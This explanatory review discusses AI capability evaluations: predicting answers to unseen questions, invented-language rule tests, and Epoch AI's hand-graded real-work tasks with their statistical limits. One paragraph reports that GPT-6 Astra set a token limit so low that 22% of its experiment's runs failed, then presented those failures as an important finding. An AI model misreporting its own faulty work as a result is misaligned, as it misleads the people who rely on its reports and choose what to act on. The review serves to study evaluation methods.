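Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, estimated the chance that an AI model would correctly answer a question that no model had answered before. Their program uses an embedding model and a small neural network to turn the text of each question into a short list of characteristics. Each AI model has a baseline and a set of weights that show how well it handles each characteristic. The baseline plus the weighted characteristics gives the chance of a right answer.

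They used 11 sets of questions from HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, with between 436 and 29,407 questions in each. The program trained on four-fifths of the questions in one set. It then made predictions for the remaining fifth and for questions from the other sets. Shang and colleagues used the AUC to measure how well it could do two things:

- rank the models on a given question by their chance of getting it right
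- rank the questions for a given model by its chance of getting them right

The program ranked both models and questions well within a single set. On other sets, it could still rank models to some extent, especially after training on bAbI or on WikiFact, a set of factual questions. Its ability to rank questions mostly did not carry over, and the AUC was much closer to 50%, which is chance level.

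Overall ability can explain this difference. A model with a high baseline on factual questions will usually be good at mathematics too, so the baseline alone helps to rank models on a mathematics question. But a model's baseline is the same for every question, so it can't help to rank questions for that model. Ranking them requires information about what makes a mathematics question hard, and the program can learn little about that from factual questions.

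The contrast may be smaller than it looks, because Shang and colleagues report the 90th percentile of the AUCs instead of the average. Each question has only one answer per model. With 60 models, half of them right, random predictions would still give a 90th percentile of about 60%, and a higher one on questions that nearly every model solves. Luck adds far less when the program ranks questions, because each model answers hundreds or thousands of them. In that case, a 90th percentile close to 50% means that predictions for about nine in ten models were at least that poor.

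There is better evidence for specific abilities within each set. The program ranked models more accurately than two simpler methods, one based on average scores and the other on the Rasch model. Both put the models in the same order on every question. The order therefore seems to change with the question's content, and the text seems to help predict how. However, a 90th percentile also favours a method whose accuracy merely varies more from question to question.

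The poor transfer between sets shows that this program could not learn from one kind of question what another kind requires, not that models' skills fail to transfer. ADeLe's ratings, which use the same scales for every test, predicted success on new tasks more accurately. Shang and colleagues advise against using predictions in place of testing a model directly on representative questions.

### Rules for invented languages

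Overall ability is less of a concern if a new test is so unusual that familiar text patterns can't help. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tried to build such tests from invented languages. They described each language's rules in plain English, gave no examples of correct output, and collected 50 responses per rule from each model. The models were GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama base model, and Qwen with and without written reasoning. None is among the strongest current models.

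In one experiment, researchers gave the model a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. They told it that the pairs were the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. In one control, they gave the same list but asked for an ordinary English story, and in another they gave no list. The table shows the median share of letter pairs in the output that were on the list, after the researchers cleaned the responses.

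| Model | English story, no list | English story, list shown | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

The results in the middle column rule out that models simply repeat the prompt. Llama's median in the new language was only 0.04%, and the difference between that and its result when the list was merely shown could easily be due to chance.

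These percentages count letter pairs, so a model could score high by stringing the pairs together into meaningless text. The translation tasks are more convincing because they have answer keys. On the easier one, every model came closer to the key than random strings did, and some matched it exactly. On the harder one, where the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt, only some models beat random strings, but exact matches still occurred. The team searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from its prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts.

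Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that the models can work with the meaning of a rule, contrary to the view that they only reuse superficial patterns. They suggest that the models fail partly because training to produce plausible text makes them favour familiar wording. If so, a model may be able to work with a rule's meaning and still have trouble producing text that follows it.

The tasks may instead test something else. Language models process text in chunks that are often longer than a letter, so unusual spelling could be an obstacle in itself. The harder translation also combines several rules about words, endings and word order, and a model might manage each rule separately but fail to combine them. Llama may have done poorly simply because it is a base model, which has had no training in following instructions.

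Matched versions of the tasks could help separate these explanations. If the number of rules is the main obstacle, models should do much better with one rule and the same strange spelling. If they still fail, but succeed with all the rules once the output looks like ordinary English, the cause is either the spelling or a tendency to produce familiar text. Telling those two apart would require a version with ordinary spelling but strange word order.

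An exact translation shows that a model can follow an unfamiliar set of rules at least once, and Zimmerman and colleagues describe their study as an existence proof. But to find out how well a score on an ordinary reasoning benchmark predicts success at such tasks, researchers would have to give both kinds of test to many models, and five set-ups are too few.

### Real work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied at the top. But when Epoch AI gave them tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand, Fable averaged about 82% and Astra 65% (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). None of the six models tested met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

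According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, an earlier round had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Six models each got their own workspace and Google account, and about the same background information as a new employee. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

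The score is the share of requirements that the work met on a rubric that Epoch AI would also apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that the company could hand the task over to the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that 65% is still a failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision. A model that scores 65% also may not be 65% of the way to doing the job, since it may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones.

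For example, GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version, had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Astra had mistaken a fault in its own test for a lack of skill in the models. Critics accused Apple's researchers of a similar mistake in the dispute over the Tower of Hanoi.

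The leading models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement. Most benchmark items are clearly defined because they have to be quick to mark. Benchmark scores may therefore predict how well a model does the parts of a job that resemble benchmark items, but miss much of the difference between two models on the rest.

The gap between Fable and Astra was also new. In the October round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had both averaged 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, the next version of Fable gained 17 points and the next version of Astra gained none. Fable rose from 166 to 174 on the index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Astra was at 169 in October and rose by a similar amount. The two models therefore made similar progress on benchmarks but very different progress on Epoch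 AI's tasks.

### What so few tasks can show

An average gap of 17 points over only 11 tasks is uncertain, because the gap between the two models varies from task to task. It is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the standard deviation of the gap across tasks is below about 25 points. Even if Fable had done better on nine tasks and Astra on two, two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 6.5% of the time by chance. Tasks from the same area probably also favour the same model, so the 11 tasks provide fewer than 11 independent comparisons. Having only one attempt per task adds more noise.

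The result is more credible because Fable and Astra are the two leading models on the index, so an analyst would naturally have chosen to compare them before seeing any grades. It would be much weaker if this gap had been picked as the largest of the 15 possible gaps between six models.

Epoch AI's choice of tasks partly explains why no model reached the standard. Before publishing the October results, it removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and the company now partly automates that step. Models will keep failing a test that drops tasks once they can do them. Such a test can still be used to compare models, but it is a poor guide to how much of the company's work they could take over.

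The result also depends on which tasks count as real work. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, built a benchmark called GDPx with 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first, ahead of Fable 5.2, though it did badly at software engineering. Fable leads on the other collection of work tasks, but both results could be right because the tasks differ.

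A single overall score can hide differences between subjects, even within benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compared earlier versions of Astra and Fable, whose overall scores at the time were 166 and 164. Astra had the highest mathematics score up to then, while Fable led in software engineering by 167 to 164.

The scoring rule matters too. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety developed with Scale Labs, uses real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the main figure is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. Under a similar all-or-nothing rule, all six models in Epoch AI's November test would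 have scored zero, erasing the gap between Fable and Astra. Partial credit reveals differences between models that all fall short, but those differences may not matter to a client who needs finished work.

Epoch AI's result is therefore a reason to doubt that two models with the same index score will be equally useful for a particular job. A research report draws on many skills at once, so the result doesn't identify a skill that Fable has and Astra lacks. More tasks would make the size of the gap clearer, but many would be needed. If the gap varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, measuring the average gap to within 5 points would take nearly 100 tasks, and someone at Epoch AI would have to grade each task by hand for every model.
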